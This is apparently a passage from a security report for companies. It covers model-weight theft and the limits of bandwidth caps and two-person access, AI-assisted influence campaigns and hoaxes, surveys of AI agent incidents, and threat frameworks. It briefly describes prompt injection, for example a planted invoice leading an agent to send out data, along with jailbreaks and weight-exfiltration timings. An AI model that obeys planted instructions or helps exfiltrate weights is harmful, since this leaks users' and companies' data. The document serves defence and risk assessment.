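Suppose a company's server cluster writes 10,000 replies at once, each at 50 tokens per second. At about four bytes per token, the replies use 16 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and the company limits outgoing traffic to 20 Mbit/s. A thief who could use the whole connection would need 4.6 days to copy a terabyte of model weights, but that would interrupt the service and alert the company. A thief who used only the spare 4 Mbit/s would need 23 days.

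| Outbound rate | One terabyte of weights | 200 megabytes of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Mbit/s | 13 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 Mbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 20 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 80 seconds |
| 4 Mbit/s | 23 days | 7 minutes |

The limit only delays the theft, so somebody has to watch for unusual traffic during those 23 days. A thief can also compress the weights, as in the Mistral leak. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the time, usually with some loss of quality. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from copying the file to a portable drive and carrying it out of the building.

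It also doesn't protect smaller secrets. If Ding's pages came to 200 megabytes, he could have sent them out through the spare capacity in about seven minutes. Protecting documents therefore depends much more on controlling who can open them and where those people can send them.

### Encryption and a second person

Companies routinely encrypt stored files, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. An administrator or an intruder who controls the server could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the server's administrator can't read, and it receives the key only after it produces a signed report showing that it is running approved software. This doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, and someone with physical access may still be able to attack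 the chip.

Under two-person access, nobody can copy the weights without a colleague's approval. A disloyal employee then needs an accomplice, a stolen login or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. The rule works best when people rarely need to copy the weights, because colleagues would tire of checking frequent requests, as users do when an agent keeps asking for permission.

An insider-threat programme looks for warning signs before a theft is complete. Ding was uploading work documents to a personal account while running another company, and Alfozan was allegedly visiting a room he was not authorised to enter. Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. Close monitoring can also make honest staff less willing to raise concerns, so a company should focus it on the few people and systems that can access the weights.

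### Who has checked the labs

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced limits on outbound data and two-person approval for access to weights. Its policy at the time was meant to protect against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically targeted the company. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect models with certain dangerous abilities. These recommendations are goals and don't establish what protection a model has today.

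These are the companies' own accounts, as are the assurances from OpenAI and Anthropic that no weights left their systems in the autumn of 2026. It would be more convincing to have an outside team try to steal a dummy file the size of a real model from the protected servers, with some of the testers starting from an ordinary employee's account. The company could then publish which RAND attacker type the team imitated and how far the team got, without revealing details of its defences.

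### What suits a smaller model

Fernhill can't afford a state-proof data centre and doesn't need one. SL2, with a few SL3 controls against insiders, is a more sensible goal.

Outbound limits would help Fernhill less than they help a large lab. Suppose Fernhill built its lease checker by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to an open model that anyone can download. If the adapter takes up 100 megabytes, someone could send it out over a 4 Mbit/s connection in 200 seconds. Fernhill should keep the adapter in one encrypted location, let only two or three people read it, require a second person to approve any copy, and log every download. It should also block uploads to personal cloud accounts and end people's access on the day they leave.

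The lawyers' corrections need the same protection. A thief can use them to train a new lease checker on whichever open model is best next year, whereas the adapter provides only today's version. Companies often leave such data in shared folders, where far more people have access to it than to the model.

Some customers may want to run the lease checker on their own computers. The Mistral leak is a reason for Fernhill to refuse, or to charge enough to cover the risk. If Fernhill agrees, it can put a different watermark in each customer's copy so that it can trace a leaked file to the customer it came from. Fernhill should also review which outside software can read its internal systems, since Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through other companies' products.

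## Companies and markets as targets of influence: case reports

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an attack on the company's reputation and covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. One group made posts and pictures that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticized American tariffs and technology policy, and seemed to belong to the same operation as a set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

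### Data-centre posts that hardly anyone saw

The data-centre group wrote its requests to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for short English comments, which X accounts then posted as if ordinary Americans had written them. It also asked for comic strips about an electricity auction, based on a real article in a regional newspaper. The posts linked to genuine news about the power grid. The group used ChatGPT for help with code for logging in to several platforms automatically, and with work reports. One report, about Facebook, recommended believable everyday personas, spare accounts and paid advertisements.

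The tariff group ordered cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. The accounts complaining about leaked data don't seem to have used OpenAI's models for their posts. OpenAI connected them to the tariff group because they shared its posts and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger within a few hours. This is decent evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show who was in charge.

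OpenAI is more confident about which country the groups operated from than about who employed them. It believes the data-centre group worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The tariff group used the vocabulary of Chinese police work, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution it belonged to. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) explains that this uncertainty is common because a platform's login records may show that a network operates from China without showing whether the government directs it.

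Most of the posts got little or no response, so OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, which gives it a motive to exaggerate the threat but not to report that the campaign failed.

In late August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which posted about AI and energy. The announcement got 3.2 million views. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reported it alongside polls that undercut its own headline. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*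 (Stan, 2026).

A search for one hashtag could easily miss other posts by the 200 accounts. But OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so X had probably found part of the same campaign.

Many Americans oppose data centres independently of any Chinese influence. In a Gallup poll cited by Fortune (2026), seven in ten didn't want one in their area. Walker cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which local opposition rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in August. Ninety posts without readers can't have contributed much to that rise. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* and Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) also found little support for the idea that China is behind the protests.

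Blaming foreign agents for genuine opposition can worsen a company's position. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers of a protest against it were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

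### Mines and fighter jets

Influence operations targeted companies before operators had language models to write their posts. In 2022 the security company Mandiant found accounts posing as Texans who objected to a plant that the Australian company Lynas planned to build in their state. The plant would process rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China dominates the supply of these metals. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* reports that the accounts warned of environmental damage and circulated photos of old protests against Lynas in Malaysia. In June the accounts also targeted Appia and USA Rare Earth in response to those companies' production plans.

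Mandiant attributed the accounts to Dragonbridge, also known as Spamouflage. Many were obvious fakes, with random characters after their names and the same inspirational quotes. They failed to start protests in Texas, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Influence Op Tries to Undermine Western Rare Earth Firms* quotes Mandiant's finding that few real people responded. More varied posts wouldn't have given new accounts an audience, and the data-centre campaign four years later also lacked one.

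In 2025 the French aircraft maker Dassault had a large sale at stake. After India and Pakistan fought in May, more than 1,000 new accounts spread material that made Dassault's Rafale jet look weak, according to French claims reported by Asia Times. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US congressional body, at first said that China had used AI images in this campaign. Its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) replaced that claim with one that the images were mislabelled photographs and video game clips.

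The correction also says that Chinese embassy officials reportedly tried and failed to talk Indonesia out of buying Rafales. Indonesia did later confirm that it would buy 42 Chinese J-10 jets. Its defence ministry had said it would consider reports about how the J-10 performed in the fighting, and some of those reports may have come from the campaign. But Arab News' *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict* (2025) reports that a J-10 shot down at least one of India's French-made fighters, so Indonesia had a genuine reason to be interested. China rejects the accusation.

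### Hoaxes with a measured effect

A false story can measurably affect a share price or a train timetable. The table includes two hoaxes from before generative AI and one honest essay for comparison.

| Date | What people saw | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A forged press release about a bank withdrawing from a Whitehaven Coal project | An environmental activist | Whitehaven's shares fell by more than 8% |
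| 2013 | News of explosions at the White House, on the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account | Hackers | The S&P 500 briefly lost $136 billion |
| May 2023 | A picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably AI-made | Unknown | The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% for a few minutes |
| May 2023 | An apparently chatbot-written article accusing iFlytek of violating users' privacy | Unknown | iFlytek's shares fell by more than 9% during the day and closed 4.26% down |
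| December 2025 | A picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England, suspected to be AI-made | Unknown | 32 trains ran late |
| February 2026 | An essay imagining an economic crisis caused by AI | Citrini Research, under its own name | DoorDash fell by 6%, Mastercard by 5.7% and Visa by 4.6% |

Reports broadly agree on the size of the market dip after the fake Pentagon photo. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) gives 0.3%, and The New Arab gives 0.29%. Snopes reports a fall of 0.26% four minutes after a prominent account shared the photo, and says only that the photo "may have" caused it. The companies in the index were worth roughly $36 trillion, so a 0.3% fall was a paper loss of about $110 billion, not the $500 billion that DW gives.

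The Associated Press hoax, described by the World Economic Forum (2025), wiped out more money in a much smaller market, without a picture. Investors had good reason to trust the Associated Press account. One of the accounts that spread the Pentagon picture was "Bloomberg Feed", a paid account with no connection to Bloomberg. The Whitehaven hoaxer also posed as a trusted organization, the bank ANZ (Money magazine's *AI and fake tweets*). In these cases, a believable sender seems to have mattered more than believable content.

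The iFlytek case is harder to interpret. The company blamed the article for the fall, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article*. But its shares had already risen by more than 70% that year, and prices that rise that fast often swing. On the Thursday, Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023) described the article's claims as unsubstantiated, but the shares still closed on Friday about 4% below their price before the fall. Either the article did lasting damage or something else was also pushing the price down.

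A fall in share price after a viral post is weak evidence of a covert campaign. Citrini's post was not covert, yet *Bearish blog post batters the market* (Arender, 2026) lists falls about as large as iFlytek's.

The disruption in Lancaster came from a sensible precaution, as Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half to inspect the bridge (1News, 2025). The picture's origin is unverified, according to *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) by the law firm CMS. Nobody knows who made the Lancaster, Pentagon or iFlytek fakes, or why, so calling any of them an influence operation would be premature.

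The hoax with the largest known audience began in January 2026, when an anonymous Reddit user, posing as an engineer at a food delivery company, claimed that it gave drivers a secret "desperation score". Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* reports that the post got 86,000 upvotes and that a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X. The user sent Platformer's reporter a fake Uber Eats badge and an 18-page technical paper, which fooled him at first. Forging such a paper used to take too much work for a prank, but AI can write one in minutes. The story was also plausible because delivery companies had mistreated drivers before. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied it. The hoax has no measured effect, and the view counts don't show whether either company lost customers.

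The same gap appears in OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Targets Deepal S07, Company Vows Legal Action* (2026), a machine-written summary about a Chinese carmaker. It says that AI-generated comparisons with competitors harmed the brand but gives no sales figures.

In 2024 criminals used a video call with deepfaked colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to pay them about $25 million. This was fraud rather than an influence operation, because the criminals had to deceive only one person with the power to make payments. The defence against it is a second check on payments.

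### Whether bots beat Cracker Barrel

In August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel removed the "old timer" leaning on a barrel from its logo. After a week of outrage it brought him back. PeakMetrics, which sells analysis of online conversations, examined a sample of 52,000 X posts from the first 24 hours. It flagged 44.5% of them as likely automated, and 49% of those that mentioned a boycott. It flagged about 24% of more than two million posts from 19 August to 5 September.

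Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* went further than PeakMetrics' analysis. PeakMetrics found that activist and meme accounts run by people had started the story, and wrote that bots "did not originate the dissatisfaction". It also found no evidence that a foreign government was involved.

Much of the published evidence for bots is that posts were repeated. PeakMetrics says that 70% of the boycott posts used identical phrasing and that some accounts posted the same message 10 to 20 times. Either a script or angry people copying a slogan could produce this pattern. Identical phrasing is also weak evidence that the bots were "AI-driven", since a language model could have worded every post differently.

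The percentages depend on how often the software mistakes people for bots. If it wrongly flagged one human post in five, a dispute with no bots would still show 20% bot posts, not far below the 24% for the whole period. Even if every flag in the first day's sample was right, almost 29,000 of its posts looked human. PeakMetrics also stands to gain from a high count, and its article warns companies that traditional monitoring tools "are no longer enough".

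Durbin (2025), in *Cracker Barrel’s inconvenient fact*, reports that the restaurant chain's sales were already declining before the new logo, so weak sales afterwards wouldn't prove that the outrage hurt them. The share price responded to public statements from identified sources, rising by as much as 6.3% after President Trump told the company to restore the old logo (Bloomberg's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025)) and by as much as 7.4% in early trading after the company agreed (Bloomberg's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025)). Bots may have made the outrage look larger in the first hours, when the company was deciding how to react, but these figures don't show whether it would have kept the new logo without the bots.

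### What a company can do

A company that monitors social media needs to know who is complaining as well as how many people are. Fernhill could check whether the accounts accusing its lease checker of leaking contracts belong to its customers, and whether cancellations and support calls have gone up. If real customers report the same thing, Fernhill should look for a leak, whoever started the story. If hardly anyone has seen the posts, a public reply might only spread them. A vendor's bot score doesn't show whether real customers are reporting a leak or how many people have seen the posts.

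When a rumour spreads, a quick denial from a trusted source seems to help. According to PolitiFact, local authorities denied within 20 minutes that there had been an explosion at the Pentagon, and share prices recovered quickly. Other people were pointing out faults in the picture at the same time, so the denial may not have been the only reason for the recovery. The "Bloomberg Feed" account is a reason not to rely on a paid badge as proof that an account is genuine. Fernhill would do better to tell customers in advance which page on its website will carry urgent news.

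A fast correction requires facts that somebody can check quickly. In Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), a minister explained that Network Rail compares unconfirmed reports with drivers' accounts, cameras and sensors while its inspectors are on their way. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, answered the Reddit hoax with specific denials, for example that DoorDash had never charged the "driver benefit fee" mentioned in the post. But his reply also showed the accusation to his own followers, and *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim* (Pringle, 2026) gives no figures on how customers reacted.

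Publishing reliable information may also discourage attacks. Edison Group's *Edison explains* cites research by Betty Liu and Austin Moss, who found that writers of fake news are less likely to target companies with robust accounting information. Such companies may differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that the information itself deters attacks. For Fernhill, the equivalent might be an outside audit of how it stores contracts.

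Platforms can stop a campaign before a company has to answer it. The accounts Linvill found had posted only two or three times each before X suspended them, which probably explains why they had no audience. Twitter used to give outside researchers the posts it removed, and DiResta's team used them to check how far campaigns had spread, but X's August announcement named no accounts. A company that reports fake accounts should save copies of the posts first, or it may lose its evidence when the platform acts.

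Provenance marks help people check where a picture came from. The industry standard C2PA attaches a signed record to a file, stating who or what made it and how it has changed since. Fernhill could sign its own videos this way, so that journalists can tell them from imitations. A missing record proves little, because many genuine pictures never had one and a screenshot doesn't keep it. Google's SynthID puts a hidden watermark in the picture. Platformer's reporter used it to learn that Google's AI had made or edited the Uber Eats badge. The watermark exposed the hoaxer, but it couldn't have flagged the viral post, which was plain text.

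EU law now requires some of these marks. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that offer AI generators must make the output machine-detectable as AI-generated, and organizations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. Organizations must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, gave companies with generators already on the market extra time to add the marks.

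A covert operator is unlikely to label its own posts, and one that runs an open model can leave out the marks. Even honest labels did little to make messages less persuasive in the experiments described earlier. The law should still make it easier to trace pictures from the large commercial generators. It helps Fernhill less against two hundred fake property managers, who write only short comments. A lawyer could also argue that a complaint about lease software isn't a matter of public interest.

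## Surveys of organizations and official guidance

Case reports come from organizations that noticed an attack and had a reason to talk about it. Surveys also cover organizations where nothing happened, so they can estimate how common attacks are. But the large surveys of 2025 and 2026 count phishing emails much better than they count hijacked agents or copied models.

### Two large surveys

The most reliable figures are in *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from DSIT, the UK government's technology department. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. 43% of the businesses and 28% of the charities had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. In its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, the Office for Statistics Regulation called the statistics clear but asked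 DSIT to state the margins of error plainly. For a simple random sample of 2,112 businesses, the margin on the 43% would be about two percentage points, and the survey's weighting probably widens it a little.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an attack:

| What had happened | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% |
| Phishing | 38% |
| A cyber crime, under the UK's official counting rules | 19% |
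| A cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |

The median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive incident was £0, and only about one in twenty reported a cost of £4,000 or more. DSIT acknowledges that a survey of this size can't measure rare, very expensive crimes well.

DSIT added questions about AI to this edition of its survey and found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had security practices to manage the risks, or about 7% of all businesses. Businesses that are only considering AI have little to protect yet, so the share is probably higher among those already using it. The headline results don't show how many businesses had an AI agent hijacked.

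The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure for precautions, with 64% of respondents saying their organizations had a process to check the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The two surveys questioned different people, so their results don't contradict each other. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the Forum had responses from 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector leaders in 92 countries. These respondents are more likely than the owner of a small British shop to work somewhere with a security team. A process for checking AI tools before deployment might also miss an instruction planted in an invoice.

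The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* reports that 87% of respondents "identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk". But the chart beneath that sentence shows whether respondents thought each risk had increased or decreased. So 87% apparently thought this risk had grown, which is a weaker claim than ranking it as the fastest-growing. Either way, the figure measures respondents' opinions about a trend.

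The Forum also asked about disinformation. Deccan Herald's *AI is accelerating cybersecurity risks at unprecedented speed* reports that 49% of organizations take it into account, but doesn't give the question asked. The figure seems to measure what organizations plan for, and Fernhill can't learn from it how many companies have faced a campaign by fake customers.

### Where the 88% comes from

Many articles report that 88% of companies have had a security incident involving an AI agent, but that figure includes suspected incidents. It comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing and securing agents. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), Gravitee asked whether the organization had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an AI agent over the previous year, so a manager who only suspected that an agent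 had opened the wrong file could answer yes.

"Incident" is also a broad word. Gravitee's examples include agents that acted on outdated or incomplete information, which doesn't require an attacker at all.

Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes a sample of 750 technology managers, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, at firms with at least 250 employees. It doesn't mention random selection. Polls like this usually draw on people who have signed up to answer surveys, and those whose companies have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer questions about them.

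VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, a survey of 107 organizations, offers a rough way to estimate how much suspected incidents add to Gravitee's 88% figure. It found that 18% had a confirmed incident and another 36% had a near-miss that they caught before it did harm, so confirmed incidents made up a third of the 54% total. If the same fraction applied to Gravitee's respondents, 29% would have had a confirmed incident. If firms with an incident were also twice as likely to take part in the survey, the true rate would be about 17%. If one in four of those incidents involved an attacker, about 4% of firms would have had an agent attacked successfully.

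The last two fractions are guesses, and a suspicion isn't quite the same as a near-miss. The real rate of successful attacks could be higher than 4%, since companies overlook attacks. Still, an 88% "incident" rate is compatible with a success rate of about 4%.

Others often drop the qualification when they repeat the number. Claw Times writes that 88% of organizations "reported" incidents, credits the figure to VentureBeat, and gives Gravitee's sample as 919 people.

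Other surveys have produced very different results. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, announced one on 16 April in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and another on 21 April in a release on unknown agents (2026). The security companies Zenity and Token paid for these surveys and helped write the questions. Economist Enterprise (2026), with support from the data-security company Rubrik, reported the highest figure.

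| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 107 | Confirmed incidents | 18% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | 445 | Security incidents involving an agent | 47% |
| VentureBeat | 107 | Confirmed incidents and near-misses | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token | 418 | "AI agent-related incidents" | 65% |
| Gravitee | 750 | Experienced or suspected incidents | 88% |
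| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | Over 800 | "Disruptive" incidents | 98% |

The two Cloud Security Alliance results differ by 18 points, which is too large a gap to be chance with samples of this size, so differences in the wording or the choice of respondents must account for most of it. None of these figures measures the rate of prompt injection.

Gravitee's claim that 1.5 million agents are "at risk of going rogue" is even less reliable. The company multiplied an average of 36.9 agents per firm by an estimated 85,250 large firms to get about three million agents, then took the 47% that respondents didn't actively monitor or secure. A few firms with hundreds of agents can inflate an average like that. CSO Online gives the unmonitored share as 53%. Since the two figures add up to 100%, someone may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

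### How the main frameworks classify the threats

Security teams often use a published list to decide what to check. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes the best-known list for language models and released the current edition on 3 August (OWASP, 2026).

Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list. Model extraction had its own entry in the first edition but lost it in the 2025 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The 2025 edition instead covered it under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry on excessive use of a model that lists both extraction through an API and training a copy on the model's outputs. That entry has since risen from tenth place to sixth, but mainly because attackers can run up huge computing bills, so a company worried about copying could easily overlook it. The seventh entry, "misinformation", is about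 a model's own mistakes, not covert influence campaigns.

OWASP's entry numbers change with each edition of its list. RAND matches its security recommendations to OWASP's risks and uses "LLM06" for the disclosure of sensitive information. In the 2025 edition, LLM06 was excessive agency, meaning an AI system with more tools or permissions than it needs. In the current edition, it is unbounded consumption. A supplier who promises protection against LLM06 should be able to specify which edition they mean.

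NIST's current taxonomy, AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al., March 2025), lists model extraction among privacy attacks on predictive AI, such as a spam filter. Its index for generative AI has no entry for model extraction but includes indirect prompt injection three times, because the taxonomy classifies attacks by the damage they do. A planted invoice might stop Fernhill's agent from working (availability), make it give a false summary (integrity) or make it send out the supplier list (privacy).

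The closest category to an influence operation is "misuse", which Cisco explains as getting a model to produce output that could harm others. This would include an operator who has to trick a model into writing propaganda, but not one who simply asks for fifty short complaints about lease software, because that request doesn't attack the model.

The third framework, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), currently in edition 2026.07, organizes techniques under 16 "tactics", such as getting initial access or taking data out. None of them is about swaying public opinion. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added data theft through an agent's tools and prompt injection that waits for a trigger. For model extraction, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, a Japanese translation, refers to an ATLAS technique for extracting information through a model's API.

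ATLAS also grades techniques as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which roughly means that they work in research, on a realistic system, or in real attacks. This is more useful than a simple list, but the grades reflect documented cases, not difficulty. For example, looking up a target's work in journals is easy but is graded only "feasible".

Influence operations mostly fall outside these frameworks, so a security team that follows the frameworks may never discuss the subject. Responding then falls to whoever notices the posts, usually someone in communications or customer service. They can answer customers but can't preserve technical evidence or judge whether a claimed leak is real. Fernhill should put one senior manager in charge of the response, probably the head of communications, and agree in advance what security, legal and customer-service staff will each do.

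### What experts' votes can tell a company

OWASP's ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This could be true of companies that restrict what their agents can do, but it is less convincing for those that rely on filters and training, because Nasr and colleagues easily got past most of the defences they tested. Counts may also be low because victims don't notice an injection, or report only the data leak it caused.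 And if low counts are taken as evidence of good defence and high counts as evidence of danger, no count could lower a risk's ranking.

According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders trusted the vote more than the incident data because one unusual year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The practitioners do know about attacks that never become public, but they underrated misinformation, ranking it near the bottom when it was near the top in the incident data.

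The exact order is not very reliable, because it depends on how OWASP combined its scores as well as on what the experts believed. With these weights, prompt injection's average position would be 3.5 at best if it came first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents. Disclosure of sensitive information was apparently second on both, so it would have ranked first if OWASP had simply averaged the positions.

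A ranking is a good checklist for a company that hasn't thought about the subject. It doesn't show how likely or costly an attack is, and the first threat might be only slightly worse than the second or a hundred times worse. It also isn't specific to any company. A hospital whose chatbot has no tools can largely ignore excessive agency. Fernhill could lose more if someone copied its model and took its lease business, a threat ranked sixth, than from a prompt injection, which is ranked first. NIST declines to recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends too much on the organization and the use.

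### Recommendations by role

Official advice is starting to cover AI agents specifically. In May 2026, several national bodies published joint guidance on them, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026). The table lists the main recommendations from governments and expert bodies with the evidence for each. "Proved" means the protection follows from the design, and "only advised" means no test or case described so far supports it.

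| For whom | Recommendation | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Limit how many requests one source can send | OWASP, via Infosecurity Magazine | Only advised against copying; Moonshot's relay accounts averaged under six requests a day |
| Model developer | Give suspected copyists subtly worse answers | NSA, CISA and FBI | Tested in a similar form; further training repaired most of the damage |
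| Model developer | Harden the routes by which weights could leave | RAND | Observed in use at Anthropic, by its own account |
| Model developer | Pay outsiders to report jailbreaks | RAND | Tested; paid competitors found thousands of working attacks |
| Model developer | Make AI output detectable by machine | EU AI Act | Observed in use; Google's watermark exposed a fake Uber Eats badge |
| Company running agents | Remove tools and permissions the agent doesn't need | OWASP, via Infosecurity Magazine | Proved, but only for the actions this makes impossible |
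| Company running agents | Assume planted text can use every tool the agent has | UK National Cyber Security Centre | Tested; adaptive attacks beat most of twelve defences |
| Company running agents | Restrict the model's access to networks and internal services | OWASP, via Infosecurity Magazine | Tested; a list of permitted sites held up the EchoLeak researchers until they found a gap |
| Company running agents | Rehearse an injection against its own chatbot | MITRE (2026) | Only advised |
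| Company exposed to public opinion | Disclose its own deepfakes | EU AI Act | Only advised as protection; covert operators won't comply |
| Company exposed to public opinion | Ask governments to sanction the firms that campaigns rely on | Adapted from EEAS, which addresses governments | Only advised |

The advice for a company exposed to public opinion is the weakest, and neither item would help Fernhill in the first hours of a rumour. There is better evidence for a fast denial from a trusted source, but it comes from one case, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which was easy to disprove.

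In the British survey, only 1% of businesses named the National Cyber Security Centre as a source of information, while 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider. A small company is therefore most likely to hear about prompt injection from its consultant or IT provider. Only 15% of businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.
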